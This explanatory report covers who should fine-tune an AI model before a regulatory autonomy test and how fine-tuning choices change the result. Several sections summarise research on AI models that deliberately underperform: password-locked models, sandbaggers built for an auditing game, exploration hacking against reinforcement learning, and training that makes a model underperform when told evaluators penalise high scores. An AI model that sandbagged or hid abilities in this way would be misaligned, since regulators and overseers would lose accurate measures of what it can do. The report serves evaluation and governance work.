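# Who should fine-tune an AI model before a regulatory autonomy test

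## The autonomy test, the fine-tuning before it, and who could do it

An autonomy test measures how well an artificial intelligence (AI) model completes long, multi-step tasks without human help. Some proposed rules would treat a model as a tool if this ability is below a certain level, and restrict or ban its developer if it is above that level. Training the model further on similar tasks before the test, called fine-tuning, can raise its score, so whoever chooses and carries out that training has some influence over the legal outcome. The developer, a government institute, or an officially approved private evaluator could do this work.

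### Models, training and tests

The models at issue are very large mathematical functions that take in text and assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Billions of learned numbers, called weights, determine what the function computes. The developer sets the weights through training, in which software compares the model's predictions with real text and slightly adjusts each weight to make the real text more probable. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and continue to change it.

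Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples or tasks. It has two main forms. In imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the trainer collects worked solutions, such as records of a skilled programmer tracking down a fault, and adjusts the model's weights until it is more likely to produce the same steps. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times without being given a solution, a grader (often a program) scores each attempt, and the training software makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

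Here x is a task, y is a solution, and p(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to that solution. Imitation adjusts the model's weights to maximize the sum of log p(y|x) over the trainer's examples. Reinforcement learning adjusts them to maximize the average score r(x, y) over the model's own attempts. So the trainer needs good demonstrations for imitation, while reinforcement learning requires tasks, a grader that is hard to fool, and usually much more computing time.

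A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that carries out its commands, returns the results and keeps going until the task is finished or the budget runs out. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025 by the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, lists the parts of a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. One of the institute's standard tests is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system, and software can check the answer automatically. The institute left open whether future tests should be narrow tasks like these or larger, more realistic ones.

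A regulator can turn such a test into a rule by setting a pass mark. Suppose it assembles 100 tasks that would each take a skilled person a working week, and sets the pass mark at 50. It would then class a model that completes 45 tasks as a tool, but not one that completes 55. A developer who wants to sell the model freely therefore wants a low score, whereas manufacturers usually want their products to do well on inspection.

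### Proposals for an autonomy threshold

The most detailed proposal is *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. It sorts AI systems into five tiers by how many of three traits they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality (breadth of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks).

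| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Authorities approve a company's assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
| 3 | Strong in all three | A national authority approves the safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including a kill-switch that nobody can remove |
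| 4 | More than 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 per second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The prohibition in tier 4 lasts until an international agreement lifts it. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, with little human supervision. Driverless cars and automated trading programs meet this definition, but GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI language model, does not.

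Autonomy is therefore one of three traits and not a cut-off by itself, but for the leading language models it comes close to being one. The institute already placed OpenAI's o3 model in tier 2 as both general and intelligent, so only its autonomy remains in question. A finding of strong autonomy would move such a model to tier 3, where the developer must prove mathematically that the system stays controllable and will never resist being turned off. The institute wrote only that such proofs "may soon be possible", so until they exist tier 3 would work much like a ban. The test result would therefore matter a great deal, but the proposal gives no list of tasks, no score and no instructions for preparing the model. Part of tier 3 also applies before training, when there is no model to test and someone has to forecast the result.

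The institute uses "Tool AI" for any system whose controllability matches the requirements of its tier, so a highly autonomous system with the required proof would still be a tool. The rule that systems below the line are tools and those above it are restricted simplifies this definition.

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Harvard researchers Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose a stricter kind of threshold, with maximum "agency levels" beyond which the law would prohibit further development or deployment, and lower limits for sensitive industries. They break agency into three parts: how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They would measure these by training probes, which are simple statistical detectors, on the model's internal activity. They would not count completed tasks,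 because they think task scores mix agency up with intelligence. They acknowledge that the approach is untried, and they don't give a figure for the maximum. If it worked, the examiner would need access to the model's internals from the start.

Osogami (2025), an IBM researcher, would regulate how AI systems are used rather than what they are able to do. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* proposes capping the number of consecutive actions a system may take without supervision. The cap could rise to T steps only after experience had shown that sequences of T − 1 steps carry very low risk. An inspector could check compliance by counting actions in the running product. Fine-tuning before a test would matter much less, since the cap applies regardless of how capable the model is.

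American bills come closer to addressing fine-tuning, through a single phrase. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal that has not become law, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit" three characteristics together. These are the ability to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, human-level performance across most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. Under that definition, an examiner has to consider easily modified versions of a model as well as the model itself. However, the bill attaches no consequences to test scores. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations may deploy them if they take part in a federal testing programme, and must pay at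 least $1 million a day if they deploy without taking part.

Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, repeat the phrase about easy modification and attach an outright prohibition to it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the announcement to September 2026. Their criteria are cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or the capacity to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, with no separate criterion for autonomy.

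In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has drafted a law that would give test scores a weaker role. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* lists dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, and counts a system as exercising them "independently" when human involvement is nominal or amounts to following the system's directions. Ministers could set test thresholds for improvement in those skills, but crossing one would count as evidence without being conclusive. The bill would also make it an offence to facilitate superintelligence, which includes activities designed to materially improve the listed skills. An examiner who fine-tunes a model to see how well it can break into networks is doing more or less that, so a law like this would have to permit such testing.

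All these drafts face a measurement problem. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure degrees of autonomy, and offers a scale from a system that performs one automated task to one that performs every task without oversight. Such a scale can organise a discussion, but it does not specify which tasks a regulator should set.

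### The nearest existing law

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing in force to a regulatory autonomy test. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's text of the Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. When the Commission decides on an individual model, *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of several criteria, such as the training data, the number of users, the tools the model can access and "its level of autonomy and scalability".

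The Act contains no autonomy test or autonomy score. The European Commission weighs autonomy together with everything else, though it writes in its published answers on AI agents that the level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The consequences of designation are also milder than those in the proposals above. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but may go on selling it. The Commission can add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, so it could set a numerical threshold later without a new statute.

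The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) explains how developers can meet those duties, but the Code does not set an official threshold either. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must define measurable, capability-based risk tiers in advance, but they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. A developer could include an autonomy score in its tiers, but it would then be assessing itself against a threshold it had chosen.

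### Why a regulator would fine-tune first

A model tested as the developer supplies it may score below its full ability. Evaluators call the work of bringing out that ability "elicitation", whether by prompting, tools, computing time or fine-tuning, and call it "under-elicitation" when that work is too weak to show what the model can do. A model trained mainly to converse may stop halfway through a long task to ask a question, or handle an unfamiliar scaffold badly, and a modest amount of training can fix these problems. A score may also be low because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model or by the people who prepare it. The AI Security Institute listed fine-tuning among its elicitation methods and admitted that all of them together fell far short of showing what a well-motivated outsider could achieve.

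Such outsiders include customers, who can fine-tune many commercial models through a fine-tuning interface, a service that accepts their training data and lets them use the result without giving them the weights. Other companies train a model further to build products on it. A thief who copied the weights could train the model for any purpose, and so could any member of the public if the developer had released the weights. A regulator who tests only the version on sale learns little about these later versions, and by the time they appear, the regulator's decision may be hard to reverse.

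Fine-tuning can also cause the opposite error, overstating what a model can do. If the same tasks are used for training and testing, the score measures memory, so the institute kept the two sets apart. Even with separate tasks, an examiner who trains a model enough may teach it an ability it did not have, then report that ability as the model's own. The American phrase "can easily be modified" suggests a limit, but the Senate bill does not define "easily". If a regulator allows fine-tuning, somebody has to decide how many examples, how much computing time and how much expert labour count as easy modification.

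### Three candidates and four jobs

The developer is the company that trained the model, and it already has the weights, the training software and the engineers who know the model's quirks. A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a public body with technical staff. An accredited third party is a private or non-profit evaluator that a public body has approved as competent and independent.

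Asking which of them should "do the fine-tuning" runs together four jobs.

- Specifying the training: choosing the method, the examples or practice tasks, the budget and the point at which to stop.
- Running it: operating the software, spotting failed runs and repairing them, and producing the fine-tuned copy, the version of the model that will sit the test.
- Holding the weights: keeping the original and the fine-tuned copy on machines under one's control, and answering for them if they leak.
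- Scoring the test: setting the held-out tasks, running the copy on them and deciding what counts as a success.

One organisation can hold all four, and a developer testing its own model often does. But an institute could write the specification, the developer could run the training on its own machines without releasing any weights, and an accredited third party could score the result. The U.S. Senate bill partly divides the work. Under it, the Department of Energy would run the testing programme, developers would hand over weights on request, and independent third parties would carry out assessments where feasible.

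The people who specify or run the training must not know the held-out tasks, because otherwise the practice material will come to resemble those tasks, even if nobody intends it. The people who score the test have to know them, so an organisation that takes on both jobs needs two teams and a barrier between them that an outsider can inspect.

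## How the choices made in fine-tuning change the test result

Suppose a regulator tests models on 400 held-out tasks, restricts any model that completes at least half of them, and classifies any other model as a tool. With good prompting and no fine-tuning, one model completes 152 tasks, or 38%. Its developer fine-tunes it briefly, and the score rises to 44%. Another party starts from the same weights, trains for longer, and gets 57%, so the regulator restricts that party's copy but not the developer's.

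These figures are hypothetical, but chance would be unlikely to explain a gap this large. If each task is an independent trial with success rate p, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/400), or about 2.5 points for both copies. The standard error of the difference between the scores is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 13-point gap is therefore about 3.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 5,000 comparisons. Each party could also defend its verdict statistically, since 44% and 57% are both more than two standard errors from 50%. The verdict therefore depends on which party fine-tunes the model, even if both are competent and honest, and a larger test would only make each party more certain.

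Whoever fine-tunes the model picks the training tasks, collects demonstrations or sets a reward, chooses a training method, decides how much computing time to use and when to stop, and picks which saved version to test. A careless or unwilling party can lower the score at any of these steps, and an overzealous one can raise it by teaching the model something new.

### Measuring what a run has missed

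An examiner can't tell how much ability a fine-tuning run has missed without knowing the model's full ability, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They trained each model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could then measure the full ability with the password and try to recover it without the password. Most of these "password-locked" models had about 7 billion weights, which was small even in 2024, and the problems were short and covered programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

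In this design, a lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow, and so easier to undo than a natural failure to show an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with toy models of 18 million weights that had the lock from the start of their training. These models could still be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples.

Prompting alone can miss nearly all of a model's hidden knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, after training meant to erase hazardous knowledge of biology. The study attacked each version with five ways of searching for a revealing prompt and six ways of altering the model's weights or internal signals. In the version with the best-rated erasure, accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test had fallen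 from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised it to 28%, and the best alteration raised it to 66%. For 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack, using at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

Recalling biology facts is very different from working independently for a week, and every version came from the same small model. Still, the result is a good reason to treat the 38% in the example as a lower bound.

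### Training tasks and demonstrations

The first decision is what to practise on, since practice on one kind of task may not carry over to another. It mostly did in the password experiments, where training on one branch of mathematics completely unlocked the others. It carried over less reliably in larger models, which were tested in a contest that the AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI, a research group, and the developer Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, Cedar and Oak, that one team had trained to hide ability. Both came from a Meta model with 70 billion weights. Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, while Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag challenges. Training Cedar on one worked science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Training Oak on demonstrations from other tests did not raise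 its capture-the-flag score, but training it on a single capture-the-flag demonstration raised the score by about 35 points.

A party that wanted a low score could train the model carefully on the wrong tasks and have genuine records of the work. An overzealous party would train it on near copies of the test.

The trainer also needs a person or a model to demonstrate the tasks. For problems with long written answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance with only one good demonstration, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. When they used worse answers from an older, weaker model, scores rose above that model's own level but often stayed far below the trained model's full ability, however many answers they added. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an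 earlier Claude.

A demonstration of a week-long task takes an expert a week, so it is tempting to fine-tune on recordings of an older model instead, but these limit how high the model can score. If the model is already better than the available experts, good demonstrations may not exist. For models that write out long reasoning before they answer, imitating a different model's records may disrupt a style of reasoning that works. All of these problems could lower the score even if the trainer doesn't intend it. A trainer with plenty of money is tempted to raise the score instead, by collecting a large library of expert records that covers every kind of step in the test. Fine-tuning on those records would teach the model the skills being tested.

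Whoever fine-tunes a model can also use the training data to lower its score deliberately. *Propensities Please* (2026) fine-tuned a model on artificial documents which taught it that evaluators act on test results and penalise high scores. The model was given ordinary data-analysis questions, each with a note that good performance would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. It underperformed on 43% of the questions before this training and on 96% after it. Such documents need not resemble the test tasks, so an inspector who looked only at the demonstrations would miss them.

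### Rewards and other methods

A trainer who lacks demonstrations can use reinforcement learning, but it can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. In the password experiments, it recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It did much worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-weight model that rarely solved a problem, which left few good attempts to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

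Long autonomous tasks probably have the same problem, because a model that fails at any of fifty steps gets no reward if the grader checks only the end result. A skilled trainer would start with easier tasks, give credit for partial progress, or begin with a few demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues found that starting with even mediocre demonstrations often led to high scores in fewer training steps. An unskilled or reluctant trainer can set an all-or-nothing reward on the hardest tasks, see no improvement, and report in good conscience that there was nothing to find. A lax grader causes a different problem, because the model learns whatever tricks score well, and these may be useless on the held-out tasks.

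The model itself might also keep its score from rising by never trying the approach that would earn a reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models trained to behave this way resisted reinforcement learning on agentic tasks in biosecurity and AI research.

OpenAI's work on its gpt-oss models is an example of serious fine-tuning by a developer. Before releasing the models' weights in August 2025, the company tried to make them as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on biological threat tasks with a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges in a programming environment. The resulting copies still scored below o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level.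 OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the larger model stayed below that level "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". A low score means more when the trainer is very good, but OpenAI chose the training, ran it and drew the conclusion, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of how good the training was.

Fine-tuning also has alternatives. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared ways of recovering ability from models trained to sandbag. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), the earlier paper found that fine-tuning worked, while adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal signals failed. The 2026 paper modifies the second technique by setting a few signals to the values they take in an honest reference.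 In a trial on eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagging and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did.

If that held for real models, the method would be attractive because it trains the model on no solutions and so is less likely to teach it anything. However, an honest reference is easy to get when the researchers installed the lock themselves, and a regulator testing an unfamiliar commercial model may not have one.

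A fine-tuning method that looks reasonable can even lower a model's scores. Earlier studies, including the one by Hofstätter and colleagues, had recovered hidden ability by training models to stop refusing harmful requests. Taylor and colleagues tried the same on their models, but none improved, and scores on most tasks dropped significantly. They think the method may have worked better in the earlier studies because the training examples were closer to the test. An examiner who relied on this method alone would have reported too low a score despite doing nothing improper.

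### Budget, stopping point and choice of version

Most of these experiments used short questions. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an autonomy test, because its model had to work through capture-the-flag challenges over up to 20 rounds of commands and replies. The researchers took 90 challenges from a competition for high-school students and used 54 for development and 36 for the test. A programming model with 32 billion weights attempted each development challenge once, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the 33 successful attempts, without help from experts or a stronger model.

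After five passes through those 33 records, the model did better than the original on the 36 unseen challenges. After ten passes, it did better on its first attempt at the development challenges, but its attempts had grown more alike, and it was less likely to succeed at least once in many tries at the same challenge. The best stopping point therefore depends on whether the regulator counts one attempt or ten, and a trainer who doesn't know the rule can easily stop too early or too late. With only 36 challenges in the test, the choice of challenges alone could also shift a score by several points.

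Wei and colleagues also tested how much they could improve the model on a small budget. The best technique, having the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure, raised the success rate by more than 40% over its starting level of 58%. This took eight hours on one high-end processor and cost less than $36. Fine-tuning gave less improvement for the money at this scale because the trainer first has to collect records and then test several versions. An examiner who spent the whole budget on fine-tuning would have under-elicited the model.

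They advise raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and showing that it has stopped. In the invented case, a similar curve for the training would show whether the score was still climbing when the developer stopped at 44%, which would mean the run was too short. But the advice doesn't fully apply to fine-tuning, because a model may keep learning for as long as it is trained. The score may then level off only near 100%, and the examiner will have measured how long the trainer was willing to continue.

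Training software saves many versions of a model, and someone has to pick one. In the auditing game, the examiners trained each model repeatedly on a single demonstration and kept whichever version gained most on the evaluation itself. This is defensible in a search for hidden ability, but it biases a score that has legal consequences. Suppose ten saved versions all have a true success rate of 50% on tasks like the 400 in the example. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 54% on average through luck alone. Versions of the same model make some of the same errors when tested on the same tasks, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still matter near a pass mark. Examiners can easily avoid it by choosing the version on separate development tasks and then running the held-out tasks once.

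An unwilling party can use the same freedom to submit an early version, or one trained for too long. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders could interpret companies' results more accurately if they knew the evaluation methods, including whether the tests used fine-tuned versions. A regulator would also want to know about the versions the party didn't submit.

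Even after an honest selection, the final test can give a misleading result if the held-out tasks are too similar to the practice tasks. The auditing game included noughts and crosses against a computer opponent that always played the same way. Fine-tuning took most models to nearly 100%, even though no test task had leaked, because they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration. An autonomy test could have the same flaw if its 400 tasks were variations on a few templates that also appear in the practice set.

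### Revealing a skill or teaching one

A regulator who sees a score rise from 38% to 57% may suspect that somebody hid the difference. The auditing game directly tested that inference. The first team prepared two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, and three honest models, some of which had odd habits such as switching languages mid-answer. The examiners had to find the sandbaggers. They spent 160 hours without being allowed to train the models, and judged only one of the five correctly, suspecting all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune on up to sixteen demonstrations, they judged two correctly.

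Fine-tuning was the examiners' best tool, and it exposed Cedar's sandbagging. But it also improved honest models. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the examiners continued to suspect it, and another, which they knew to be honest, gained 10 points on reasoning problems. They missed Oak's sandbagging because they ran out of time to train on capture-the-flag tasks. The contest had only one team of examiners and very few models, so its results can't be used to estimate error rates. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. They conclude that removing underperformance is more practical than detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an autonomy threshold, which depends on what the model can do. Proof of sandbagging would matter only if the regulator wanted to punish someone for it.

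Oak also shows that a gain can be too large to be explained by sandbagging alone. The password raised its capture-the-flag score by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35, so about 22 points came from something else. The demonstration may have taught Oak a new skill, or it may have brought out an ability that Oak had failed to show even with the password, such as using the tools properly. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened, and the same uncertainty applies to the 57% in the example.

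Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure the difference. They start from how much each demonstration surprises the model. If the model gives solution y to task x the probability p(y|x), the surprise is −log₂ p(y|x) bits, which is small when the model already expected that solution. The trainer records the surprise of each of n demonstrations just before training on it, and adds these up. After training, the trainer measures L, the average surprise of new demonstrations of the same kind. The excess description length is then

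EDL = (sum of the n surprises during the first pass) − n × L.

Suppose it takes 60,000 bits to encode 1,000 demonstrations, each encoded before the model trains on it, and the finished model needs 50 bits for each new one. The excess is 60,000 − (1,000 × 50) = 10,000 bits, which is roughly how much useful information the training put into the model. If the answers are random, the excess is about zero, because a model can memorise them but learns nothing that helps with new cases.

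When fine-tuning reveals a skill, the total should be small for the improvement it brings, and each further example should add less. One example may be enough to settle which of its existing skills the model should use, which would explain why a single demonstration had such a large effect in the password experiments. When fine-tuning teaches a skill, the total is large, and each example may add more than the last for a while as the model combines the parts of the skill. Donoway and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with a method that trains only a small set of weights. The smaller method began to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the training revealed a skill, and at 1 bit or more when it taught one.

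A regulator could not use this as a legal test yet. The experiments covered models with 1 to 14 billion weights on arithmetic and reasoning, and the theory covers only imitation, not the reinforcement learning that a long autonomous task would probably need. The result also changes with the training software and its settings. Learning the required answer format produces an early burst of improvement that can make the result harder to interpret, and learning the scaffold's commands might do the same in an autonomy test.

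In the experiments, teaching a model multiplication first reduced the information needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. Fine-tuning on that task had looked like teaching a new skill, but now looked like revealing an existing one. A trainer could therefore teach the skill in one run and submit only the next run for inspection. To prevent this, the information count would have to start from the weights the developer originally supplied.

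How much this matters depends on what the rule is for. If it concerns the model as the developer sells it, skills that the examiner added should not count. If it concerns what a customer or a thief could turn the model into, as the Senate bill's phrase about easy modification suggests, the resources needed to add a skill matter more than where it came from. If the extra 13 points take a few hundred dollars and a weekend, 57% is the fairer figure, but if they take hundreds of expert recordings and a month on a large computing cluster, 44% may be fairer. The regulator would have to set a limit on these resources before anyone starts training, because once the scores are in, each side will favour the limit that produced the score it likes.

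## The access that fine-tuning requires

Once a regulator has set the training tasks and budget, someone has to fine-tune the model. Unless the weights are public, an outside evaluator can do this only through access that the developer provides, which could be anything from an online form to a full copy of the weights. Deeper access lets the evaluator do more but puts more of the developer's property at risk. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) discusses how to secure deeper access.

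### Public fine-tuning interfaces

The route that requires the least access is the fine-tuning service that a developer sells to ordinary customers. OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes one such service. The customer uploads up to 50,000 practice tasks and a grader, and OpenAI runs the reinforcement learning on its own computers. The customer gets back charts of the scores and the name of a new model, which it can query like any other. It also gets the three saved versions that scored best on a separate set of tasks.

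OpenAI uses software to screen the training data before fine-tuning starts, then checks the finished model's behavior in 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model. These checks make sense for a public service, but they hinder evaluators. A training set of successful computer break-ins might not pass the screening. A model that passes the final check has probably kept much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so it may refuse some test tasks, and its score will then partly measure refusal.

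The evaluator can tell from rising scores that some training took place, but it can't see whether the service trained the same weights that the developer intends to sell, or whether the developer's own engineers would have improved the model more with the same tasks.

The question hardly arises for the strongest closed models, because commercial fine-tuning services don't cover them. OpenAI's guide lists only o4-mini, a model from April 2025, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set its shutdown for October 23, 2026. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page lists o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, neither of them Google's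 strongest model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Amazon's cloud business as the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude, but it offered only Claude 3 Haiku, the most compact model of its generation.

A regulator would therefore have to get the developer to provide fine-tuning access specially. A developer that has closed its commercial service may have less software and fewer staff ready to do this.

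### Adapters

Google's service trains an adapter for each customer instead of rewriting the whole model. An adapter is a small add-on that changes how the model behaves. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* describes the common low-rank kind, known as LoRA, as two small matrices that modify the model's weights when it runs.

Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights. Take one table, W, with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which makes 67,108,864 weights. Full fine-tuning can change every one of them. A low-rank adapter leaves W alone and learns two thin tables: B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. Each holds 131,072 numbers, so the adapter has 262,144 parameters, or 0.39% of the number in W. For an input x, the computer then works out

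Wx + B(Ax),

which is the same as replacing W with W + BA. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. It limits the change to 16 independent directions, and a trainer who wants more can pay for a higher rank.

Because A and B contain the whole change, the developer can store it separately from the model. At two bytes per number, this adapter takes up about half a megabyte, compared with 134 megabytes for W. The developer can load the adapter when the evaluator sends a request and delete it after the test. The developer could even let the evaluator keep the adapter, since it does nothing without W, although its shape reveals that the layer is 8,192 numbers wide.

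Adapters also save memory. A common method of training every weight uses about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its latest adjustment and some running averages. A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. With an adapter 0.39% as large as the model, the same method needs about 6 gigabytes for the adapter and 200 gigabytes for the unchanged model.

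It's less clear how much performance an evaluator loses by training only low-rank adapters. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, which introduces a training service that offers only these adapters, says they match full fine-tuning for many important uses, especially reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, which covers both methods, says full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. An evaluator limited to adapters can at least train at several ranks. If the score keeps rising with the rank, the adapter is probably too small to show what the model can do.

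### Turning off the filters

An unfiltered interface works the same way, except that the developer switches off the screening and the final check. The evaluator can then submit any demonstrations, including records of an expert breaking into a practice network over hundreds of commands. Ideally the developer starts the run from a helpful-only version of the model, so that the training doesn't also have to overcome refusals. The resulting copy may be more dangerous than any model on sale, and the developer has to keep it away from customers.

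This route can teach long agentic behavior by imitation if someone has recorded the behavior and each record fits within the amount of text the model can handle at once. But if the interface accepts only demonstrations, the model can't learn by practising. The evaluator still can't inspect the weights or confirm how the developer ran the training.

Evaluators have wanted this kind of access for years. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the non-profit METR, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes the center's conclusion that it would need to do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. Google DeepMind later shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside testers but did not let them fine-tune either model, according to *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*.

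A lack of resources, as well as secrecy, can prevent outsiders from fine-tuning a model. When OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss, it was about to publish the weights. It still asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the training, which it said would take too many resources. The review lasted several weeks and covered records of the model's attempts and details of the training. The assessors could criticise the work, but they could not find out whether a different trainer would have got a higher score.

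### Custom loss functions

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss. In ordinary imitation training, the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the demonstrations. An evaluator might want a different loss, for example one that also penalises the model for giving up early. Using a different loss doesn't necessarily require access to the weights.

Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how to split the calculation between two computers. The evaluator sends in the training text. The developer's server runs the model and returns the log-probability, log pᵢ, of each piece of that text. The evaluator's own machine uses these to compute the loss L, and works out how much L would change with each log-probability:

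gᵢ = ∂L / ∂(log pᵢ).

The evaluator sends back only the numbers gᵢ. The server treats them as constants and adjusts the weights to lower the sum of gᵢ × log pᵢ, which moves the weights in the same direction as the evaluator's own loss would.

Suppose L is the sum of the squared log-probabilities, and two pieces of text have log-probabilities of −1 and −3. The derivatives of L are then g₁ = −2 and g₂ = −6, so the server pushes the second log-probability up three times as hard as the first. The evaluator can do this without sending the server the formula for L or receiving any of the model's weights. The extra pass through the model increases computation by half and can triple the time. Fireworks AI documents the same arrangement.

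The loss can depend only on the probabilities of the text, so an evaluator can't use it to suppress an internal signal that seems to accompany sandbagging. The evaluator sends numbers to the server but can't verify that the server applied them.

Tinker offers this control for open-weight models with 1 billion to more than 1 trillion weights, and lets customers download the fine-tuned weights. For closed models, the guides from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google describe how customers can supply their own grader, but not their own loss function. A developer could let an evaluator use a custom loss function without revealing the model's internals, so the technical excuse for withholding that option is fairly weak.

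### Practice with tools

A model usually needs practice with tools to learn long autonomous tasks, and ordinary grading interfaces are poorly suited to that. Microsoft runs a customer's grading code for at most two minutes on one processor core, with no network connection. Such a grader can check a short answer but can't spend an hour rebuilding a large program and testing whether the model has repaired it. Microsoft also has a grader that runs on outside machines, but only in preview.

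The best commercial precedent is a beta service that let GPT-5 use a customer's tools during training, which OpenAI's Hang and Zhou describe in their talk *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). OpenAI ran the model and changed its weights, while the tools and the grader stayed on the customer's computers. In each attempt, the model called the tools over the internet, read their output and chose its next step. OpenAI labelled every call with an identifier for that attempt, so the customer's grader could score the whole sequence along with the final answer. InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC* (2025) adds that the training could strengthen or discourage early choices, such as which tool to use, depending on how the attempt ended.

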